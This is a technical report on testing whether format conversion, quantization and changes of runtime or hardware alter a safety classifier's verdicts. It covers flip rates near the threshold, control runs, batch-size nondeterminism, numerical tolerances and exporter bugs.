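# Verifying that format conversion and quantization preserve a safety classifier's decisions

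## What conversion changes in a safety classifier, and why the threshold matters

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that decides whether a message, an image or another model's output is harmful. Chat services run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and online platforms run them on posts and uploads. Developers usually train and evaluate a classifier on a server in a research framework such as PyTorch, but the deployed version may have to run on a phone, in a browser, or on a graphics processor (GPU) that is expensive to run. Engineers therefore convert the model to a format that suits the hardware and often quantize it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits.

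Format conversion and quantization are meant to preserve a safety classifier's decisions, but both alter its arithmetic, so the score for a given input shifts slightly. Although most decisions stay the same, the shift can reverse a decision when the score is close to the threshold between harmful and harmless.

In this report, the *reference model* is the classifier as its developers evaluated it before conversion, on a fixed software and hardware setup. The *converted build* is the exact file, runtime, settings and hardware that will serve users. A *flip* is an input on which the two give different verdicts, and the *flip rate* is the share of such inputs. A *missed-harm flip* is a harmful input that the reference model flags but the converted build passes. A *false-alarm flip* is a harmless input that the reference model passes but the converted build flags.

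### How a verdict arises

An encoder-based classifier condenses the whole input into a list of numbers, and its last layer computes a single number from them, the logit z. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1. The service flags the input if the score is at or above a threshold. Because the logistic function rises with z, each score threshold has an equivalent logit threshold. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and 0.9 to about 2.2. The distance between the reference score and the threshold is the *margin*.

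Many classifiers produce one score per category of harm. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) took the maximum over the categories to get a single score from commercial moderation services of this kind. Under that rule, a message is flagged if any category is above the threshold, so when a message is just below it in several categories, conversion could cause a flag by raising any one of those scores. Microsoft's Azure service returned only a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category, not a probability, so a tester cannot tell whether a 3 was nearly a 4.

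The other common design is the generative guard model. One example is Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues built from the language model Llama 2 7B. It takes a list of harm categories and a conversation, and generates "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories. A language model generates text in units called tokens. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Since "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as the score.

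A service that reads only the word the model writes also has a threshold, even if nobody chose one. If the model always writes its most probable token, and that token is always "safe" or "unsafe", it writes "unsafe" exactly when the logit of "unsafe" exceeds that of "safe", which is a threshold of 0 on the difference between the two logits. Existing guardrails typically keep the label and discard the probabilities, a practice that *ProbGuard* (2026) criticizes for reasons unrelated to conversion. With only the labels, someone checking a conversion can see which decisions have flipped but not how close the others are to the threshold.

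Written verdicts can also fail to parse. When Inan and colleagues gave the same task to a Llama 2 7B model they had not trained for it, the model produced only malformed outputs. A verdict can therefore be flagged, passed or invalid, and the surrounding software needs a rule for invalid ones.

### From trained model to deployed build

The first step of conversion, export, turns a PyTorch model from a Python program into a graph, which is a fixed list of operations and the arrays of numbers (tensors) that pass between them. PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025) does this by tracing the tensor computation, eliminating nearly all Python control flow and recording which input shapes the result is valid for. Export leaves out code outside the traced function, which usually includes the tokenizer, text truncation, image resizing and the threshold comparison. Developers have to rebuild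 these steps in the deployed application.

The exporter then translates each operation into operators that the target format supports. PyTorch has thousands of operators, and the toolchain described in PyTorch's *Architecture and Components* breaks them down into a much smaller set of basic ones. A decomposed operator is mathematically equivalent to the original, but it may produce different intermediate results and round at different points.

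The formats and runtimes that matter most here are these:

- ONNX is an open graph format for machine-learning models, and ONNX Runtime is a program that runs such models on many kinds of hardware, according to Microsoft's *ONNX Transformations*.
- TensorRT, which NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* covers in detail, compiles a trained model into a program for one type of NVIDIA GPU.
- LiteRT is Google's engine for running models on phones and other devices. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *LiteRT*, present it as the successor to TensorFlow Lite, whose .tflite file format it keeps.
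- ExecuTorch is the PyTorch project's own route to phones and embedded devices. Nachin, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *ExecuTorch*, describe how it reduces a model to fewer than 300 core operators and can hand parts of the graph to specialized chips.

Before running a graph, these tools rewrite it for speed. ONNX Runtime computes constant parts in advance (constant folding) and merges neighbouring operations (fusion), such as a convolution and the normalization step after it. Nearly all of its optimizations are on by default. Most are mathematically equivalent to the original operations, but a few for GPUs are approximations. ONNX Runtime's developers call the effect of these approximations on accuracy negligible because using them changed the score of BERT, a widely used text encoder, by only 0.02 points on a question-answering test (87.05 versus 87.03). Many individual answers could still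 have changed if the gains and losses cancelled out.

The model is compiled next. For each layer, TensorRT's builder times several implementations on the actual GPU and keeps the fastest. When two are about equally fast, small variations in the timings can determine which one it keeps, so two builds from the same model will typically not return bit-identical results, according to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*. By default, the compiled file works only with the TensorRT version and GPU model it was built for. LiteRT can compile on the user's own device, and according to Google it falls back automatically when the chosen accelerator does not support an operation. The same file can therefore run different arithmetic on two phones, which is why the definition of a converted build includes the runtime, the settings and the hardware.

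Nachin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that conversion pipelines other than their own often lead to numerical mismatches. ExecuTorch's exported graph still runs inside PyTorch, which makes debugging easier because a developer can test a quantized model there and expect the results on the phone to match "almost exactly". But even small numerical differences can flip decisions on inputs that score near the threshold, and a test inside PyTorch doesn't check how the model runs on the phone.

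In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe how they built a safety classifier and converted it to run on a phone. They started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, removed 4 of its 16 layers and narrowed the rest. They trained it as a safety classifier, applying 4-bit rounding during training and using a larger guard model as teacher. They also cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a verdict needs. They then traced the graph, passed it to XNNPACK, a library of fast CPU routines, and produced a file for ExecuTorch. The model shrank from 2.8 GB to 0.4 GB. Cutting the output layer does not change the difference between the "safe" and "unsafe" logits, but it can raise the probability of "unsafe" if the software now normalizes over 20 tokens instead of 128,000. The same threshold on that probability could then flag more inputs as unsafe.

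### Number formats and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude and a mantissa that holds its digits. Fewer exponent bits narrow the range of values, and fewer mantissa bits widen the steps between them. The bit counts and limits below come from NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* and *Quantization Schemes*; the step sizes follow from those figures.

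| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Step just above 1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.001 | as FP32 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.001 | up to 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | about as FP32 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | up to 448 |
| INT8 | none | none | set by a scale | −128 to 127, times the scale |
| INT4 | none | none | set by a scale | −8 to 7, times the scale |

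TensorRT enables TF32 by default, so a build described as FP32 may multiply with 10-bit mantissas. PyTorch has a similar switch and recommends turning it on for matrix multiplications if the network does not need full precision.

In FP16, a sum above 65,504 overflows to infinity, and further operations on infinity can give NaN ("not a number"). Ordinary comparisons with NaN are false, so an application that flags a message when "score ≥ threshold" is true will pass a message with a NaN score without any error. Very strict thresholds can also fail, because FP16 values just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. Every probability above roughly 0.99976 rounds to exactly 1, and a threshold of 0.9999 flags all of them. Comparing logits instead of probabilities avoids this rounding problem.

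Even with the format fixed, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a sum in FP16 contains 2048, 1 and 1. Representable numbers just above 2048 are 2 apart, so 2048 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds to 2048. Adding the second 1 gives 2048 again. Adding 1 + 1 first and then 2048 gives 2050, the correct answer. A neural network layer adds up thousands of products, and fused or reordered operations add them in a different sequence. NVIDIA therefore promises that TensorRT's results will be close to the original framework's, but not bitwise identical, even when TensorRT preserves every rounding step in the model (NVIDIA's *Quantization Workflows* gives the reason). The same message can also get a different output when its position in a batch changes or when the other messages in the batch do.

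### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each real number x by a small integer q. With a scale s and a zero point z, the integer that stands for zero, the rule is

q = clip(round(x / s) + z),  and on the way back  x̂ = s × (q − z),

where "clip" moves any value outside the integer range to the nearest end of it. The scale, as ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* defines it, is the width of the data range divided by the width of the integer range.

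Suppose we convert a layer to INT8 and its weights range from −0.500 to 0.775. The scale is 1.275 / 255 = 0.005, and the zero point is −28, which maps −0.500 to −128 and 0.775 to 127. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.1234 / 0.005 = 24.68, which rounds to 25. Adding the zero point gives the stored integer, 25 − 28 = −3. Converting back gives 0.005 × (−3 + 28) = 0.125, an error of 0.0016. With 4 bits, the same range has only 16 levels, so the scale grows to 0.085 and the same weight converts back to 0.085, an error of 0.038. A value of 0.900 is outside the range, so INT8 would clip it to 127, which converts back to 0.775.

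Widening the quantization range reduces clipping but makes each step coarser, which increases rounding error. Engineers ease this tradeoff by giving each channel, or each block of neighbouring weights, its own scale. TensorRT uses symmetric quantization, which fixes the zero point at 0, and requires blocks of 64 or 128 weights for INT4. Fedorov and colleagues used groups of 256, with a scale equal to the largest absolute weight divided by 7.5. In their scheme, if the weight with the largest absolute value in a group is positive, it becomes 7.5, rounds to 8 and is clipped to 7, losing about 7% of its value.

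*Post-training quantization* applies this rule to a finished model without retraining it. *Quantization-aware training* includes the rounding during training, so that the other weights can learn to compensate. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so the backward pass usually ignores it. NVIDIA says quantization-aware training generally recovers accuracy better. But retraining changes the weights, so the new model may match the old one's accuracy while misclassifying different messages.

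Engineers also choose how to quantize activations, the intermediate values that a layer passes on, which differ from input to input. *Static quantization* fixes their scales in advance. Engineers run sample inputs through the model and record the ranges, a step this report calls *range calibration* to distinguish it from the calibration of scores. *Dynamic quantization* computes the scales while the model runs, which takes longer but adapts to each input. ONNX Runtime's developers recommend dynamic quantization for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current text classifiers, and static quantization for convolutional image models. Static quantization is risky for a safety classifier if the sample contains only harmless inputs, because activations that occur only on harmful inputs may fall outside the recorded range and be clipped.

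Hardware can also affect the results. On some x86 processors, ONNX Runtime uses an instruction that adds two products of 8-bit numbers into a 16-bit result. The largest value that fits is 32,767, so the processor reduces any larger sum to that value. For example, 255 × 127 + 255 × 127 should equal 64,770 but becomes 32,767. Newer x86 processors and Arm chips do not have this problem.

### How a score error becomes a changed verdict

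All these effects change the verdict through the score error. Let s now stand for the reference logit of an input, t for the threshold and s + e for the logit from the converted build. The verdict flips only if the error e moves the logit toward the threshold and is larger in size than the margin |s − t|. An error of 3 logits doesn't change the verdict on a message already above the threshold if it raises the logit further, but an error of 0.01 flips the verdict on a message 0.005 from the threshold if it moves the logit toward the threshold.

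How often this happens depends on how many inputs lie close to t. Suppose the error is −0.08 for every input. The inputs that flip are then those with reference logits between t and t + 0.08. If it is +0.08, they are those between t − 0.08 and t. In both cases they fill a strip of width |e| next to the threshold. Write f(t) for the density of reference scores at the threshold, meaning the share of all inputs per logit of width. The strip holds about f(t) × |e| of the inputs, provided the density hardly changes across it. If errors vary from input to input but do not depend on the score, averaging over them gives

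flip rate ≈ f(t) × mean |e|.

Upward and downward flips partly cancel in the total number of flags. What remains is

change in flag rate ≈ f(t) × mean e,

which for a constant bias b is f(t) × b.

Suppose about 5% of messages fall in a band one logit wide around the threshold, a density of 0.05 per logit, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 logit. The mean absolute error is then 0.1 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.08 logit, and the flip rate is 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, or 0.4%. In 10 million messages, about 40,000 verdicts change, with 20,000 going from flagged to passed and 20,000 from passed to flagged. The total number of flags barely changes, so someone monitoring only that total would miss these flips. If instead every score drops by 0.1 logit, the flag rate falls by 0.5 percentage points, and 50,000 messages go from flagged to passed with none going the other way.

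In the random case, nearly all the flips come from the 3% of messages within 0.3 logit of the threshold. A message right at the threshold flips half the time, one 0.1 logit away flips about 16% of the time, and one 0.3 logit away flips about once in 740 times.

The operator's choice of threshold matters because it determines f(t). Scores from a good classifier tend to form a large hump of harmless inputs and a smaller one of harmful inputs, with a valley between them. Few inputs score near a threshold in the valley. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more harmful inputs moves it onto the slope of the harmless hump. If the density there is 0.2 per logit, the same build with the same errors flips 1.6% of messages. The operator can estimate f(t) with only the reference model and a sample of real traffic, by taking the share of inputs that score within a quarter of a logit on either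 side of the threshold and dividing it by 0.5.

The formula is an approximation, and its weakest assumption is that errors do not depend on the score. Clipping, for example, can cause the largest errors on unusual inputs. Where the assumption fails, the mean absolute error must be measured on inputs near the threshold, because an average over all traffic, most of it plainly harmless, may be too low or too high. The formula also does not distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. If one in ten messages near the threshold is harmful, about 2,000 of the 20,000 downward flips in the example are missed-harm flips.

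Published accuracy figures constrain the flip rate only loosely. Fedorov and colleagues report that the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 9.0% of harmless English messages, while Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 flagged 8.4%. If both models saw the same test messages, their verdicts differ on at least 0.6% of the harmless ones, the net change, and on at most 17.4%, which would mean that they had no false alarms in common. Only a message-by-message comparison would narrow that range. In French, the share flagged rose from 1.2% to 7.2%, so on the same assumption at least 6% of the harmless messages changed verdict. The two models were trained separately, so quantization alone does not explain these differences.

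## Choosing the reference and checking the comparison itself

A message-by-message comparison measures the effect of conversion only if nothing else differs between the two runs. The engineer who exports a classifier usually also rewrites the code around it, moves it to other hardware and changes the batch size. Any of these changes can flip a verdict even though the network is intact.

The reference should be the setup that produced the evaluation results, because those results are the reason for trusting the classifier. If the developers measured its error rates in BF16 on a server GPU, the reference is the BF16 model on that GPU, even though FP32 would be more precise. An FP32 run of the same weights is a new build and needs its own comparison with the reference. If nobody recorded the evaluation setup, the team has to choose one and repeat the evaluation on it.

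### What to fix before comparing

| What to fix | How it can change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Weights | A model name may now point to a newer version than the one the developers evaluated. |
| Tokenizer | Another version may split or normalize the text differently, so the network receives different input. |
| Chat template | The template adds role markers and, for a guard model, the list of harm categories. If a category is missing, the model may pass messages that belong to it. |
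| Truncation length | A build that keeps 256 tokens never reads a threat at token 400. |
| Image resizing and colour order | Cropping can remove the harmful part of a picture. Swapping red and blue produces colours unlike those in the training images. |
| Runtime version | A new version may merge or reorder operations differently, which changes the rounding. |
| Hardware and batch size | Both influence which routine does each multiplication and in what order it adds. |
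| Precision flags | A default such as TF32 shortens the mantissa without any change to the model file. |
| Threshold | If one program flags at "score ≥ 4" and the other at "score > 4", they disagree on every input that scores exactly 4. |
| Verdict parser | A parser that searches the output for "safe" also finds it inside "unsafe". |

Preprocessing can matter more than quantization. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, compared squashing whole photographs to fit an image classifier's input size with resizing and cropping them, as PyTorch's torchvision library does. The choice changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the 0.12-point loss from quantization. Someone who changed both at once could have blamed quantization for a loss that came mostly from preprocessing.

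It helps to compare the two models twice. In the first comparison, the tester preprocesses each input once and feeds the same numbers to both models, which isolates the network. Rane (2026) did this in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* with four image classifiers and a sentiment classifier. In the second, the tester sends the raw text or image through each application's own code. Flips that appear only in the second comparison come from the code around the network.

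The application can also misread the output. Rane points out that LiteRT's static INT8 recipe returns 8-bit integers, which the application has to convert back to real numbers. With a scale of 0.1 and a zero point of −20, a logit of 1.0 is returned as the integer −10. If the application reads −10 as the logit and the threshold is 0, it passes a message that the model scored as harmful.

Settings don't always show which hardware ran the model. In one of Shin's tests, ONNX Runtime listed TensorRT as available but ran the model on the CPU because a library file was not on the search path. Inference took 11.83 ms instead of 0.41 ms. A tester who looked only at the outputs would have attributed them to the wrong hardware.

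Apple's NeuralHash, designed to recognize known images of child sexual abuse, is a documented case in which hardware changed the output of a safety system. A neural network reduces each picture to a 96-bit hash, and software looks for that hash in a list made from known images. A developer named Ygvar published instructions for exporting the network to ONNX, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Ygvar warns there that the exported model's hash "might be a few bits off" from one computed on an iOS device, and that hashes also differ slightly among iOS devices. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes the same warning. Ygvar attributes the differences to floating-point arithmetic but gives no figures for how often they occur. Each bit records whether a number is above or below zero, so a small arithmetic difference can flip the bit when the number is close to zero. If the lookup requires all 96 bits to match,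 one flipped bit can make it miss a known image.

A tester should save a record of both setups with the results. Chen (2026) did this in *The Integer Alibi* when comparing two kernels, the routines that carry out an operation on the hardware. For each run, Chen stored cryptographic hashes of the prompts, weights, tokenizer and quantization settings, along with the inference software's version and the kernel's name. The analysis script stops by default if a field is missing or if two runs differ where they should match. Chen took the kernel's name from the software's log rather than from the settings, so the record would also show whether the software had silently fallen back to a different kernel.

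### Control runs and the noise floor

Two setups that are meant to be identical may still disagree on a few inputs. Their flip rate is the *noise floor*. Without it, nobody can tell whether a flip rate of 0.2% for a converted build comes from the conversion. Four control runs, each changing one thing, measure the noise floor and locate its source:

1. **Run the reference again** on the same machine with the same batches, after restarting the program. The logits should be identical to the last bit. If they aren't, something random is still active. The model may be sampling its words instead of always taking the most probable one, the image code may be cropping at random, or a shared server may be grouping the inputs differently each time. The tester should fix this before going on, because it will contaminate every later comparison.
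2. **Change the batch size**, for example from 1 to 32. If verdicts flip, the verdict on a message depends on what else arrives at the same moment, and users of the deployed service will see the same effect. If many verdicts flip, including clear ones, the likely cause is a mistake in padding, the filler that brings short texts in a batch up to the length of the longest.
3. **Change the hardware**, then the number of threads and the runtime version, one at a time. A few flips near the threshold mean that the evaluation results hold exactly only for the original machine. More flips than that suggest that a precision flag has a different default on the new one.
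4. **Export the model without quantizing it.** Flips that the earlier runs didn't produce come from the export, from a precision default in the new runtime or from rebuilt code. If the tester skips this run, these flips will look like an effect of quantization.

Rane ran these controls on all five classifiers. In strict FP32, no verdicts flipped on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, although TensorRT's default build, which allows TF32, flipped a few. Even a handful of flips in a control run is therefore worth investigating for a small classifier in FP32. Slight differences in scores are less alarming. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Difference in inference between pytorch model and exported onnx model*, a user ran the same software container on many machines and found that the original and exported models gave identical outputs on almost all of them, but differed by up to 0.00001 on one.

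The noise floor can't be subtracted from the build's flip rate. Suppose the reference and the unquantized export disagree on 0.1% of inputs, and the export and the INT8 build disagree on 0.5%. The reference and the INT8 build could disagree on 0.4% to 0.6%, depending on how many of the export's flips quantization reverses. The tester has to compare the reference with the final build directly and use the intermediate runs to find which step causes the flips.

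### Precision and batch size

Language models, including generative guard models, usually run in 16-bit formats, where the noise floor is often above zero. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 setups, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models always chose their most probable token, so in exact arithmetic all 12 setups would have given the same answers. On 500 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's answers diverged on more than 90% of problems in BF16 but only 2.2% in FP32.

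Accuracy varied much less. Its standard deviation on those problems across the 12 setups was 1.04 percentage points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The study's largest figure, 9.15 points, comes from a test with only 30 problems, where one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one point where two answers diverged. In one run, the model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In the other, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have". The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so it went from ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125 to almost exactly 0. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the change looks like one rounding step in one logit. If a guard model's "safe" and "unsafe" BF16 logits lie in that range, the gap between them can only be a multiple of 0.125. Exact ties will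 occur, and the verdict will then depend on how the software breaks them.

Yuan and colleagues also tested storing the weights in 16 bits while doing all the arithmetic in FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and this method used 34% less memory than full FP32. A team could lower its noise floor this way, provided it also repeated the safety evaluation in the new setup.

Researchers disagree about where the variation comes from. Yuan and colleagues point to the order in which parallel threads execute. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this as the main explanation. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns the same bits every time, and running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. Instead, the result changes with the batch size. When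 a batch is small, the software may split each long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy, then add up the parts. With a large batch, each core can do a whole sum. The two methods add numbers in different orders, so they round differently. Since a server's batch size depends on traffic, the same request can get different answers at different times.

To show the effect, Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, again always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 continued one way and 8 the other. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42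 seconds.

If Thinking Machines is right, a rerun with fixed batches should match bit for bit, and a tester shouldn't dismiss a mismatch as normal GPU behaviour. Rane's and Chen's reruns matched exactly, which supports this. The long answers in these experiments exaggerate the risk for a guard model that writes its verdict first, because its verdict depends on only one token. If a guard model writes out its reasoning first, its output can diverge at any token up to the verdict.

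Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how batching affects safety behaviour in chat models that refuse harmful requests, not in separate classifiers. Across 15 models, the flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. The best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often its wording changed between batch conditions (a correlation of 0.91), while the type of safety training showed no detectable association. Kadadekar also reran 55 apparent flips from three small models. Of these, 22 recurred with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant kernels, which is good evidence that batch size caused those 22.

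Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes kernels that give the same results across GPU types by using only a standardized multiply-and-add operation.

### The same INT8 model on different hardware

Two INT8 kernels can still produce different results for the same layer, even though integers add up to the same total in any order. The hardware multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products into a 32-bit total, which is exact as long as it doesn't overflow. The kernel then multiplies the total by the activation scale a and the weight scale w, and rounds the result. One kernel may compute (total × a) × w and another total × (a × w), and the two can round differently.

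Chen isolated this step by running INT8 versions of two Qwen3 language models on one GPU and changing only the kernel. On the smaller model, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart. But the two kernels never produced the same text as each other, even in the largest run, which used 64 prompts. When Chen fed them identical inputs layer by layer, though, their outputs never differed by more than one BF16 step, and only about five values in a million differed at all.

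To see how such small differences change decisions, Chen had both versions predict each next token of the same fixed texts. They disagreed on 769 of 16,384 tokens, or 4.7%. The rate was 34% among the tenth of positions where the two leading tokens were closest, and zero where their logits were more than about 9 apart. The kernels agreed on every text tested when Chen rounded the weight scales to powers of two, which normally makes multiplying by them exact. The disagreement rate would probably be lower than 4.7% for a guard model, because most messages are clearly safe or clearly harmful, whereas ordinary text often has several plausible next words.

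Shin did a similar experiment across devices, running one INT8 file of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on several processors with the same 1,000 images. In FP32, every pair of devices agreed on all 1,000. In INT8, a Raspberry Pi 5 and an NVIDIA Jetson's CPU, which use the same integer kernel, also agreed on all 1,000. The four pairs with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965, so about 4% of decisions depended on the device. The differences didn't show up in overall accuracy because gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

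Two of the disagreeing devices had Arm processors. This is compatible with *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), which according to Chen found identical 32-bit totals across different Arm code paths, because identical totals can still give different results after rescaling. Chen's power-of-two remedy did not work on Shin's devices. Between a desktop Intel processor and the Raspberry Pi, it reduced agreement from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the scales.

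Some chips don't use the scales in the file. Qualcomm's AI chip ignored them without an error message, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The compiler for DEEPX's chip rejected the file, which is safer because the failure is visible.

Shin tested one unit of each device, and the finding that a shared kernel gives identical decisions is based on one pair. Still, a 4% disagreement is large enough that a team should repeat the comparison on every type of hardware it will deploy on. A test on a developer's Intel machine is weak evidence of how an INT8 build will behave on Arm phones.

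### Why numerical tolerances are not enough

Export tools often include a numerical check of their own. The older one in PyTorch, described in PyTorch's *VerificationOptions*, has a default relative tolerance of 0.001 and an absolute tolerance of 0.0000001. In the usual formula, an output passes if

|difference| ≤ 0.0000001 + 0.001 × |reference output|.

PyTorch's *onnx verification* marks that check as deprecated. Its replacement, in PyTorch's *torch.onnx.verification* (2025), reports the largest absolute and relative differences with histograms but sets no limit, so the engineer has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The function in PyTorch's *torch.onnx.testing* (2025) raises an error if outputs don't match, but unless the engineer supplies other inputs, it uses the example inputs from the export, which may be a single dummy message.

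Optimum, Hugging Face's export tool, applies an absolute tolerance whose default depends on the type of model, according to the *optimum-onnx documentation*. Exceeding it doesn't necessarily stop the export. In the forum thread *Openai/whisper-large-v3 ONNX validation*, a user described exporting a speech-recognition model whose output differed by up to 0.0066, against a tolerance of 0.001. Optimum saved the file and reported that the export had "succeeded with the warning". An automated pipeline that only checks for a finished file would have accepted it.

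A build can pass such a check and still change a verdict. Suppose a service flags messages at a score of 0.9, which is a logit of 2.1972. The reference gives a message a logit of 2.1980 and flags it, while the converted build gives it 2.1965 and does not flag it. The difference is 0.0015, which is within the limit of about 0.0022 that PyTorch's older check allows. A build can also fail the check without changing a verdict. If another message's logit drops from 6.0 to 5.0, the difference is more than 160 times the limit, but the service still flags the message.

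For a generative guard model, a check that uses a relative tolerance on logits can miss a changed decision. If the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" are both around 20, a tolerance of 0.1% lets each move by 0.02, so the gap between them can change by 0.04. A message that originally gets 20.01 for "unsafe" and 20.00 for "safe" can have those values swapped, which reverses the decision, and still pass the check.

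In experiments, too, the size of the numerical differences did not match the number of changed outputs. Rane saw logit differences of up to 0.0045 in exports that flipped no decisions, while small rounding differences between Chen's kernels changed hundreds of tokens.

The tester can compare the largest difference with the margins to rule out flipped decisions. If no logit in the test set moved by more than 0.0045, the decision can't have flipped for any message in the set with a margin above 0.0045 logits. But the logit of a message outside the test set may move by more than that.

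### Comparing verdicts and counting invalid outputs

Scores alone don't reveal an error in the threshold comparison or the parser, so the tester also needs to compare final verdicts. For a generative guard model, this means counting invalid outputs as a third outcome. Here is an invented result for 10,000 messages:

| Reference verdict | Build flags | Build passes | Build's output is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
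| Flagged | 590 | 4 | 6 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,380 | 10 |
| Invalid | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Twenty-seven verdicts changed (0.27%), but a script that discards every message with an invalid output finds only 9 flips (0.09%). The effect of the extra changes on users depends on how the service handles invalid outputs. If it lets those messages through, 10 messages that the reference flagged now reach users, rather than 4. If it blocks them, it blocks 15 messages that the reference passed, rather than 5.

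The parser can also create false flips. Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes in refusal behaviour by hand and found that only 17 were genuine. Most of the others were errors by the automatic scorer, such as when a model had refused both times in different words. The estimated flip rate after correction was about 0.16%; the uncorrected rate for safety prompts was 0.51%. A single reviewer made these judgments, so the corrected rate is uncertain. Testers should save the full text of every output so that someone can read the ones whose verdict changed. They should also run both models' outputs through the same parser before testing the parser in the deployed application.

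## Faults that converters and compilers introduce

Some verdicts change because of bugs in the converter or compiler. These bugs can produce a build that computes something different from the original model, no matter how precise its arithmetic is. They are easy to miss when they don't cause a crash, because the build still loads, runs and returns plausible scores.

### What goes wrong in exporters

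Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2024), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, studied the exporters that turn PyTorch and TensorFlow models into ONNX files. They first surveyed 92 engineers who use Hugging Face, where developers share models. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 32 had run into some. Nineteen engineers reported crashes, and the same number reported performance differences between the original and converted models. Of the 16 who explained clearly how they deal with such problems, seven ask other users for help and five test the converted model. Only about 4% of the people invited took part, so these numbers are a rough guide at best.

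Jajal and colleagues then analysed 200 bug reports, 100 for each exporter, chosen at random from those that developers had closed with a fix. In 148 of them (74%), the bug was in node conversion, the step that replaces each of the framework's operations with ONNX operators. The replacement is not always one for one. For example, one PyTorch operation returns both the largest value in each row and its position, while ONNX needs two operators for this. Another 19 bugs were in the exporter's optimization step.

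Crashes made up 56% of the reports. In another 33%, the exporter wrote a valid model that gave wrong results. Of these 65 silent faults, 30 came from mistakes about data types, 13 from errors in the exporter's algorithms and 11 from mistakes about tensor shapes. In a simple type mistake, an exporter might turn whole-number division into ordinary division, so that 7 divided by 2 would give 3.5 instead of 3 without a crash.

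The 33% is a share of bug reports, not of conversions. It may understate silent faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it. The reports date from 2023 or earlier, so they describe PyTorch's older exporter. The newer one, based on torch.export, may have different bugs.

Jajal and colleagues measured how often conversion fails by running both exporters on 1,761 real models from Hugging Face and 3,544 synthetic models that a program assembled at random from supported operators. They loaded the converted models into ONNX Runtime and counted a mismatch if any output value differed from the original's by 0.0000001 or more.

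| Outcome | Real, PyTorch | Real, TensorFlow | Synthetic, PyTorch | Synthetic, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to convert or load | 389 | 540 | 743 | 1,557 |
| Ran, but mismatched | 11 | 9 | 100 | 220 |
| Ran and matched | 1,361 | 1,212 | 881 | 43 |
| Mismatches among those that ran | 0.8% | 0.7% | 10% | 84% |

Jajal and colleagues report mismatches in 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) and 320 of 3,544 synthetic ones (9%). However, only 1,244 of the synthetic models ran, and 26% of those mismatched.

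Rounding alone can cause a mismatch without any fault, because one rounding step in an FP32 number just above 1 is 0.00000012, which is over the limit. The test also compared output numbers instead of predicted classes, so it can't show how many decisions changed.

The low rate for real models may underestimate how often faults occur, because the test used the "dummy inputs" that come with each model. A dummy input is typically a small array of arbitrary numbers in the right shape. It can reveal a fault that affects every input, but it will usually miss one that appears only with long texts, padding or pictures of another size. It also doesn't show whether conversion changes the decision on messages that score near the threshold.

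Some versions of a model can fail to convert even when others succeed. Jajal and colleagues ran 305 versions of T5, a text model, through the TensorFlow exporter, and 122 failed at some stage for reasons they could not determine. An engineer who retrains a classifier should test its conversion again, even if the architecture is the same.

### Why combinations of operators matter

Jajal and colleagues found that mismatched and correct synthetic models used nearly the same operators, which suggests that engineers can't prevent mismatches by avoiding particular operators. For the PyTorch exporter, the mismatched models contained 58 kinds of operator and the correct ones 59, with all but one or two in common.

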